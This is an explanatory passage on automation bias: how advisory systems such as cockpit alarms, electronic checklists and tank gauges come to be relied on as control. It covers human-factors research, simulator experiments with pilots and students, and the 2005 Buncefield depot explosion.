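# When automated advice is used as control: cases, causes and remedies

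## What it means for advice to turn into control

Many automated systems are designed to give advice. A warning device shakes a pilot's control column when the aircraft seems about to stall, and a program marks a suspicious patch on a medical scan. A person should then weigh the output and decide what to do. In practice, people often stop weighing it, and the system ends up making decisions that its makers never meant it to make alone, even though its software hasn't changed. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described the problem in cockpits and industrial plants around 1980. It has since appeared in hospitals, cars, public offices and programming tools.

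One instance is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). Users accepted the system's output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, preferring the unlikely theory that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

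Accounting software of this kind is an advisory system, meaning that it informs, warns or recommends and leaves the decision and the action to a person. Every such system has a design envelope, which is the conditions and manner of use for which it was designed, tested and approved. Keeping a branch's books and proving a theft are different uses, and the second requires far more of the software. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or on its silence, without checking it independently. A person who does nothing because no alarm has sounded is relying on the alarm as much as one who responds when it rings. An independent check is a judgement reached without the system's output, so that the two are unlikely to fail together. For example, an auditor can check the accounts independently by counting the cash and rebuilding the takings from paper receipts, but not by rereading the system's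 printout.

Advice has turned into control once the output determines what happens, whatever the person's formal role. A signature or a click may still follow.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for how much of a task a machine does comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people steer remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of computer help, and introduced a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one, which the person may reject. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and reports afterwards, reports only if asked,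 or doesn't report at all.

The important line here is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person does something, whereas from level 6 on the system acts unless a person intervenes. Strictly advisory systems are at levels 2 to 4. A system that asks for approval and then acts has already taken over the action and leaves the person only the decision.

Advice and control can rely on the same computation. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA memorandum on airline cockpits, describes a hypothetical onboard computer that weighs the cost of flying around bad weather against the discomfort of flying through it, then navigates over the best course. For readers who dislike the idea, it suggests replacing "navigate over" with "recommend to the crew". With that change, the crew carries out the last step instead of the computer. For the same reason, a system's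 level of automation describes its design but gives little information about how crews use it. If a crew accepts every recommendation without reading it, a system designed at level 4 operates at close to level 7.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the task the machine has taken over. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm does nearly all of the gathering and analysing and none of the rest. Even this modest-looking automation takes over part of the decision when a person relies on it entirely to notice events, because nobody can decide what to do about an event they haven't noticed. Wiener and Curry had made much the same point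 twenty years earlier. They classed alarms as automation because alarms perform a monitoring task. They also distinguished automated control, in which a person monitors the machine, from automated monitoring, in which the machine monitors the person, and treated the two as independent dimensions.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the errors they produce

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, meaning reliance where checking would have given a better result. The paper links it to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is under-reliance, meaning ignoring or rejecting a system's output when following it would have been better. Abuse, discussed below, concerns designers and managers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust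 in Automation*, describe misuse as failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and so rely on a system inappropriately, which fits the idea of a design envelope.

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are the common cause of disuse, and that many occur because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one operation out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy operations. Over 100,000 operations, it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is none. A crew that learns to ignore this alarm will usually be right, but the habit can be dangerous. Wiener and Curry describe an airliner that approached its runway far too fast. The ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots when they are dangerously close to terrain, went off three times. The captain continued, crossed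 the threshold at 184 knots, 61 knots above the reference speed, and ran off the far end. One person was seriously injured.

Two mechanisms of over-reliance are easily confused. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" more broadly, for over-reliance in general, including the loss of vigilance. Wiener and Curry reproduce a letter in which an airline training manager complained about complacency in the sense defined here. Good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 became inactive when they returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. This is one manager's observation, with no comparison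 group.

The resulting errors also come in two forms. The first, an error of omission, means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. One crew in Wiener and Curry's collection entered a northern latitude for its starting position when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. The navigation computer gave no warning, the crew noticed the mistake only after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the computer in flight.

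An error of commission means doing something wrong because the system advised it. At Denver in 1976, the stall warning of a Texas International DC-9 went off at about 150 knots, just as the nose was due to lift. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal. The crew believed the warning, braked, and overran the runway, severely damaging the aircraft and causing some injuries. Wiener and Curry doubt that the pilots had much choice but to treat the warning as genuine, even though both had met false stall warnings on takeoff before. They had a split second to decide, and continuing the takeoff might have been much worse if the aircraft could not fly. An error of commission therefore does not prove that the user was careless, because users over-rely on a system only if a better check was available in the time they had.

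Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and note that intentions, workload and time pressure affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a system and still have no time to switch it on. Presumably people also follow aids they doubt when the queue is long, and in that case lowering their trust would change little. Lee and See also note that a user may trust a system as a whole without distinguishing what each function or mode can do. Such a user has no particular reason to become more careful as the system nears the limits of what it was designed to do.

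### Backup devices that become primary

Wiener and Curry included the central question of this subject in a list of research problems about alarms. They asked under what conditions operators rely on warning systems "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether that is sound practice. A backup alarm is meant to catch the rare lapse by someone who is already watching, for example, the altitude. Once the crew waits for the alarm, only the alarm is monitoring the altitude. Wiener and Curry also worried about "smart" alarms that would suppress obvious false alerts and rank the others. There was good reason to want these, since the Boeing 747 had 455 separate warnings and cautions. But the logic might become too complex for crews to check whether an alert was valid, and that would itself lead to over-reliance.

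They conjectured that when equipment fails often, operators expect failures and become adept at handling them, and that when it almost never fails, there is little to detect. An intermediate level of reliability, they suggested, may be "quite insidious" because it gives an impression of high reliability and leaves the operator unprepared for a failure. They presented this as plausible and had no experiment to support it. They also saw value in warning devices, and credited the ground proximity warning with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain since 1974, despite its false alarms.

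In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable removes the operator wherever possible, but leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People therefore cannot do the basic job of monitoring for rare abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But the operator will not notice that the alarm has failed if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to require operators to keep a written log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

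The half-hour limit may not extend as far as that passage suggests. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance experiments mostly test simple perception, such as spotting a light, while a pilot who monitors fuel must combine speed, distance, burn rate and the quantity left in the tanks. They considered it an open question whether attention to that sort of reasoning declines in the same way.

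Bainbridge also argues that when engineers can fully specify a decision, even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". One remedy is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

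People who follow advice respond more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence of actions for themselves, Bainbridge writes, and they get no practice in thinking. An operator who just carries out the computer's instructions serves only as a link between the computer and the plant, and a cheaper, more reliable device could do that. Operators also become less able to disagree with the computer, because their manual skills fade without use, as does the running picture of the plant that they build up as they work. Some operators took this picture so seriously that they came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

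### What a lost check costs

Suppose an automated aid misses 2% of faults, a person working alone misses 10%, and the person acts correctly whenever the aid flags a fault. If both check everything independently, a fault gets through only when both miss it, which happens for 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of faults. If the person checks only when the aid flags something, every fault the aid misses gets through, so the rate is 2%.

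If the person still examines a share *c* of the unflagged cases, the share of faults missed is 0.02 × (1 − 0.9*c*).

| Arrangement | Share of faults missed | Missed per 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the aid | 10% | 1,000 |
| Both look at everything | 0.2% | 20 |
| Person skips one unflagged case in ten | 0.38% | 38 |
| Person skips half of the unflagged cases | 1.1% | 110 |
| Person looks only when the aid flags something | 2% | 200 |

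Even the last arrangement misses only a fifth as many faults as the unaided person, which is a large part of why the shift is hard to notice or resist. Results improve after the aid arrives, and nobody has cause to complain. But an owner who justified the system by multiplying the two error rates promised 20 missed faults and will get 200. Even if the person skips only one unflagged case in ten, the system will miss nearly twice as many faults as promised.

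Multiplying the two miss rates can also understate the combined rate when the person is still looking. If the aid tends to miss the faults that people also find hard, so that the person misses half of the faults the aid misses, the combined miss rate is 1% even when the person makes a full effort. The aid's 2% miss rate also holds only in the conditions it was designed for. In conditions where the aid misses 30% of faults, a person who waits for its flags misses 30% too, while a person with no aid would miss 10%. A person and an aid looking independently would together miss 3%.

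Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object to the common view of people as components of work systems, a mechanical analogy they trace back to Newton and La Mettrie. The calculation above treats the person this way, as a filter with a fixed miss rate of 10%. But that rate depends on practice and on what the rest of the system leads the person to expect, so it may change once the aid is introduced. This weakens the 0.2% figure more than the 2% figure, because only the 0.2% assumes that the person keeps performing as before.

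### Three routes to control

Sometimes automated advice turns into control without anyone deciding that it should, because a single user or a small crew stops checking it. Lee and See report that the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Such a change may leave no written record, and the procedures may still require a check that no one makes.

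An organisation can also turn advice into control by rearranging work around the aid. It may cut staff, raise the number of cases per hour or train newcomers only to use the tool, until even people who want to check the advice independently have no practical way to do so. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator's role becomes a by-product. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, operators relied on the alarm to know when to stop filling tanks. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher on the Post Office case who blames "the gross failure of management" rather than any technical failing. They also compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS to show how far policy and training shape reliance on similar technology. The Army tended to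 rely on the system and the Navy on the human operator, and both had mishaps.

Finally, an owner may hand over authority openly. Automatic landing was already a candidate for this when Wiener and Curry wrote. Some engineers wanted the pilot to stay in charge of the final approach, helped by a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's view of the runway. Others thought pilots could only add error by intervening, and wanted the autopilot to land the plane while the crew watched with their hands off the controls. An airline that openly chooses automatic landing changes the design envelope to match the use. Engineers can then test the equipment as a controller, limit the conditions in which it may act and fit a second system in case it fails. These steps are hard to arrange while everyone still describes the device as a backup.

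Openly giving a device authority to act also carries risks. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on takeoff and automatically feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. It was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. In March 1979, on a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism caused the device to feather the right propeller, although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died. Investigators later learned that the device had often gone off by mistake on aircraft of that type.

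## Simulator experiments with pilots and automated warnings

Accident investigators can establish that a crew followed a false warning, but they can rarely tell what the crew would have done without it. In a simulator, an experimenter can introduce the failure, leave the correct reading on another instrument, and compare people who have an aid with people who don't. Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago did much of this early work in the 1990s and coined the term automation bias.

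### False reports of an engine fire

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had airline crews in a flight simulator decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's state and prompted them to shut down engine 1, which was supposedly on fire. But the ordinary engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and engine 2 was in worse condition. Three quarters of the crews with the sensing checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of the crews with paper. The crews with the sensing checklist also discussed less information before acting. The groups were small, so these proportions are rough.

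In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In some events, the automation set a new altitude, heading or radio frequency incorrectly and gave no alert, although the displays showed the discrepancy. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. In another event, a message announced an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who responded to the message shut down the engine.

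Yet when asked about such a case, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that throttling the engine back would be safer than shutting it down. About two thirds of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. A pilot's own account is therefore poor evidence that the pilot checked for other signs, and an airline that relied on debriefings would underestimate how often its crews act on a single message. However, the study had no comparison group without the warning system. Pilots also routinely practise engine fires in simulators, which may have made this one more believable than it would have been in flight.

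### The same task with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made the missing comparison, using students. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates worked through eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

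The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events and a wrong directive on another six, such as announcing a gauge problem that did not exist. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
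| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the six silent events, which were identical for both groups, aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) and unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one aided student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Unaided students' accuracy on the six wrong-directive events comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. It is so high partly because a student who received no false report of a gauge problem could be correct by doing nothing.

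Across all 100 events, the students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than those without it. They gained 11.2 where the aid was right and lost 6.2 where it was wrong or silent. According to the summary of the 1999 paper, the participants without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. At the same rates of gain and loss per event, the aid would have lowered the total number of correct responses only if it had failed on more than about one event in five, rather than 12 in 100. An airline deciding whether to install such an aid would need to know more than the total, because this score counts a late call at a map point and the shutdown of a healthy engine as one error each.

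Students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at only about 81% when it prompted them correctly about 94% of the time, yet they still failed to check it. Overconfidence in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors well. A better predictor was whether a student agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the tasks, which correlated at 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.66 with errors of commission. Students answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes. Students with the aid didn't track the target measurably better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

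### Whether people look at the other instruments

A person who follows a wrong directive may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was.

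Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall preference for the computer. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was. Another 69 students, given a version about a car with an oil-pressure warning, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look at the other instruments, because students weighed both sources sensibly when shown them together. On this account, errors of omission and errors of commission are both failures of vigilance.

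Individual scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Reading a story is also very different from handling an emergency. The students had no other task, and the text told them how reliable each source was, which pilots are rarely told in the cockpit. The scenarios show that people can use conflicting evidence when someone sets it out for them, but a pilot under pressure may still notice a normal gauge and give it too little weight.

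### How a suggested route changes what people consider

A silent warning system gives the person no prompt to look, but a recommendation can mislead even someone who is looking hard, because it affects which alternatives they compare and which details they examine. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment on this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather in four cases.

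Ten pilots had a sketching tool that let them build a route point by point while the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route automatically at the start of each case. All three groups could see the same weather data.

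In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a storm. In each group with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which turned back towards the destination close to the storm. Only two of the sketching pilots took it, and six stayed further north. This was partly because sketching pilots zoomed in on the map to choose the next leg, saw how near the storm the shorter leg ran, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both routes were acceptable in this case, so the change in the pilots' reasoning had not yet done any harm.

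In the second case, pilots who could get a route from the computer did better. Only one of those 20 failed to go north, while four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than they would have used going north. Three of the ten sketching pilots had never opened the wind display.

The third case contained the planted weakness. The computer treated the forecast as certain, and its default suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorm cells in Texas that might grow together. Of the ten pilots in each group, one chose this route when sketching his own, three when they could request routes, and four when they received it automatically. Layton and colleagues treat this as evidence that a design can induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. The 40% should be compared with the 10% who chose it unprompted, and a gap of that size can easily arise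 by chance in groups of ten (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3). The first case is stronger evidence that the suggestions changed behaviour, because the route choices there differed far more than chance would explain, although no one chose badly.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketching pilots, so they were not blindly accepting the computer's answer. Several drew the better western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the eastern route by default, without questioning the forecast around it. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

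Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label because it gives designers little idea of what to change. Alberdi (2009), a review of computer alerts, criticizes the term for a similar reason. People may miss a problem through several mechanisms when an alert is absent, and the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. For the flight planner, Layton and colleagues suggested displaying the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They warned that pilots might then fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one.

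The timing of automated advice may matter as much as its content. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, compare experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. When students saw a computer's answer before giving their own, they were wrong 27% of the time if the computer was wrong and 13% if it was right. In other experiments, students recorded their own answer before seeing the computer's. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own answers or for the computer's. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Because one figure is an error rate and the other reflects a single choice about payment, they cannot show how much the order changed reliance. They suggest, however, that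 recording an independent judgement first could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

### A second person, instructions and accountability

An obvious remedy is to add another person. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which 48 students flew the simulated task alone and 96 flew it in pairs. In each pair, one student operated the controls and the other helped to monitor while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

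The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs showed no such improvement. The arithmetic problems may be part of the reason, but the experiment had no pairs in which the second student only monitored. Real co-pilots are busy too, though. Skitka reports that professional crews in a companion simulation at NASA Ames made the same kinds of error, although that simulation had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

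The experimenters also varied the instructions. They told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must check them. They told a third group that people tend to over-rely on such aids, explained what errors of omission and commission are, and also told them to check every directive. Half the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

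| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| May check the directives | 3.84 |
| Must check the directives | 3.31 |
| Must check, with teaching about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the teaching made a reliable difference, and it reduced only errors of commission. Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" produced a statistically significant improvement by itself. No measure reduced the number of missed events. Perhaps trained people can become suspicious of a wrong directive but have no cue to check when the system stays silent. Even the best group, which had heard about the problem shortly before, followed 43% of the wrong directives.

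Accountability produced mixed results. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments on accountability with students and commercial pilots. The student results appeared in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), where participants were held accountable for different parts of their work. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. What they were accountable for mattered, so telling people only that their work will be reviewed may not be enough.

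The same kind of pressure had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the 1998 study. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pressure may also have made little difference because professional pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Employers should therefore be cautious about expecting experienced staff to improve as the students did.

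### Expertise, workload and rare failures

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed these experiments together with research on how people monitor automation. They concluded that experts as well as novices show both complacency and automation bias. They also concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In Skitka's experiment, teaching reduced one kind of error by about a third and left the other unchanged, which fits the conclusion about training if "prevent" means "prevent entirely". Layton and colleagues likewise found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance in the route-planning task.

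According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while also watching for failures of an automated engine monitor. They caught fewer failures when the monitor's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They did well when monitoring the automation was their only job. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias as people shifting their attention from the automated task to the work that still needs them. Much of this shift is sensible, because an aid is usually installed partly to free people for other work, and one that they have to watch continuously saves them little effort.

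Failures come far more often in these experiments than in service. Skitka's aid went wrong 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes, so the number of errors per session does not show how many occur on a normal flight. The share of failures that people miss is more useful, and frequent failures should make that share smaller if Wiener and Curry's conjecture is right. The students had also been told in advance that the aid would make mistakes. A pilot who has seen an alarm work correctly for years has had no such preparation, so these experiments may understate how often a rare failure goes unnoticed.

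Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Students working for course credit had little to lose by trusting the aid, and for some of them it may have been reasonable to skip a check that took effort and usually confirmed the aid's advice. The gauges were also always right by rule, so every wrong directive was easy to classify as an error. Real gauges fail as well, so a pilot who sees a fire message and a normal temperature reading cannot be certain which to believe.

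Researchers are still running experiments of this type. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how the kind of error an automated aid tends to make affects people's trust in it and dependence on it when they steer simulated drones away from collisions. Its question is related to Mosier and Skitka's, but it does not repeat their tests with airline pilots.

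## Buncefield 2005, where operators filled tanks by the alarm

Staff at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, knew their equipment well and knew that it often failed, whereas most people in the simulator experiments were new to the aids they used. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire spread to over 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

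The main official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major accident hazards. The oil company Total ran this part of the depot for Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, its joint venture with Chevron, which had a board but no employees. Total's supervisors took in fuel from three pipelines and stored it in tanks until road tankers collected it.

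### The layers on Tank 912

The tank that overflowed, Tank 912, could hold 6 million litres. A mechanical gauge measured the petrol level and sent the reading to a screen in the control room. The gauging system sounded an alarm at each of three set levels. A separate switch with its own sensor, positioned above those levels, was supposed to stop the flow automatically.

| Layer | Purpose | What it needed in order to work |
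|---|---|---|
| Gauge and display | Let the supervisor follow the filling and stop it in time | A working gauge and someone looking |
| "User high" alarm | Prompt the supervisor at a level the supervisor chose | A working gauge and someone responding |
| "High" alarm | Warn that the level was nearing the maximum working level | A working gauge and someone responding |
| "High-high" alarm | Give a last warning before the independent switch | A working gauge and someone responding |
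| Independent high-level switch | Close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound an alarm | Its own sensor and circuit |

Four of the five layers depended on the same gauge. If it stuck below the alarm levels, none of the three alarms would sound, however high the petrol rose.

### How the alarms came to control the filling

The "user high" alarm was designed as a prompt, so it was natural for supervisors to wait for it. The "high" and "high-high" alarms were warnings that a tank had been filled too far. But the Competent Authority found that the eight supervisors relied on all three alarms to control filling, each in his own way. Sometimes they let the level pass the "high" alarm. Less often, when storage space was short, they let it reach the "high-high" alarm, and occasionally they went beyond that. The written procedures gave no guidance on which tank to fill, or on whether a supervisor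 could ever deliberately fill one past these levels.

Wiener and Curry had asked when operators start to use a backup warning as their primary device. One answer is when they are short of space. *Lessons from Buncefield* (Hailwood, 2009) describes how such a habit can spread. An operator discovers, by accident or from a colleague, that the process runs just as well on its alarms and automatic cut-offs. If managers tolerate this, it becomes accepted practice. Hailwood adds that some sites use the space between the two upper alarms as extra storage, which is a criminal offence in some countries. He does not name Buncefield as one of these sites.

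Filling tanks by the alarm is riskier because the alarm has to work every time. Suppose a crew that watches the level lets one filling in 100 reach the alarm level, and the alarm, or the response to it, fails one time in 100. Then one filling in 10,000 will go past the alarm level. If the crew waits for the alarm every time, one filling in 100 will go past it, even though the alarm is just as reliable.

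Overfills were not rare enough for a depot to ignore. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) cites a US operator's figure of one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a depot that fills two tanks a day would have an overfill about every four and a half years.

Brazier (2009) reports that a tank gauge at Buncefield stuck in August 2003, causing a near miss, and that the supervisors on duty on the night of the explosion had received certificates of competency less than a week earlier. The High Court ruled on civil liability in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009). According to Process Engineering's *Total facing £750m damages bill following Buncefield ruling*, the court found that the control room still had no written procedure for filling tanks after the near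 miss, and that this led to poor monitoring and "an improper reliance on alarms".

### The night of 10–11 December

A delivery of unleaded petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, and the reading on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The alarms therefore could not sound, so the supervisor, who was relying on them, had no signal that anything was wrong. The petrol then reached the independent switch, which did not work. By 05:37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the roof.

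There was no wind, and a white cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load and people outside the depot noticed it and alerted staff. The supervisor in the control room tried to divert the delivery to another tank, but misunderstood which pipeline was connected and shut off the wrong one. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably ignited by a spark from the pump.

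Petrol was arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, entered between 03:05 and 05:37. If no road tanker was drawing from the tank, the screen would have shown it about three quarters full when it overflowed.

Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. In the 24 minutes between the overflow and the explosion, the pipeline would have delivered 220 cubic metres at the lower rate and 360 at the higher one. The Competent Authority estimates that more than 250 cubic metres escaped, which fits an increase at about that time. If the flow rose before the overflow began at 05:37, the stuck gauge failed to register somewhat more than 1,400 cubic metres.

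### Why a frozen reading was easy to miss

At 550 cubic metres an hour, the level should have risen by about 9% of the tank's capacity every hour. Checking the display twice, an hour apart, would have shown that the reading had not changed. But the supervisor first had to bring up the tank's window, because the system's only screen could fully show just one tank at a time. Supervisors often stacked three or four windows, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others.

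Even a supervisor who saw the frozen reading might not have known what it meant. The supervisors controlled only one of the three pipelines, the Finaline. Other sites controlled the remaining two, including the one that was filling Tank 912, and the supervisors had no instrument to show whether these pipelines were running or how fast. They could try to work out the flow from how fast the tank's level rose, but a tank might be supplying road tankers while it filled, and several tanks might be filling at once. An unchanging reading could mean that the gauge was stuck, that the pipeline had stopped, or that petrol was leaving as fast as it arrived. To tell these apart, the supervisors needed a measurement that didn't come from the gauge.

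Shift handovers added to the confusion. The handover form covered only the Finaline, and the supervisors were not paid for the roughly 15 minutes they tried to set aside for handover. Large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving through two pipelines that night, and the Competent Authority found evidence that the supervisors were unsure which pipeline was filling which tank.

They also had little power to stop a delivery from the two outside pipelines. They could telephone another terminal, rely on the independent switch, or have someone operate an emergency call point on the neighbouring site. The tank display had a red "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

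The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s. Much of the increase came when a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Storage space was tight, and supervisors moved batches between tanks to avoid overfilling them. They worked 12-hour shifts without fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their week to 84 hours. Management tried to recruit another supervisor, but an existing one resigned as soon as a new one arrived. The supervisors also resisted an extra post because they would have lost overtime pay.

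A single accident cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. The supervisor might still have waited for the alarm if rested and given a better screen, or missed the frozen window at three in the morning despite never having used the alarms to control filling. But the missing flow data seems especially important, because without it even an attentive person had little to compare with the gauge. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when a tank's level did not match its filling data.

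### Relying on a gauge that nobody trusted

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The supervisors did not use the electronic defect log properly, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

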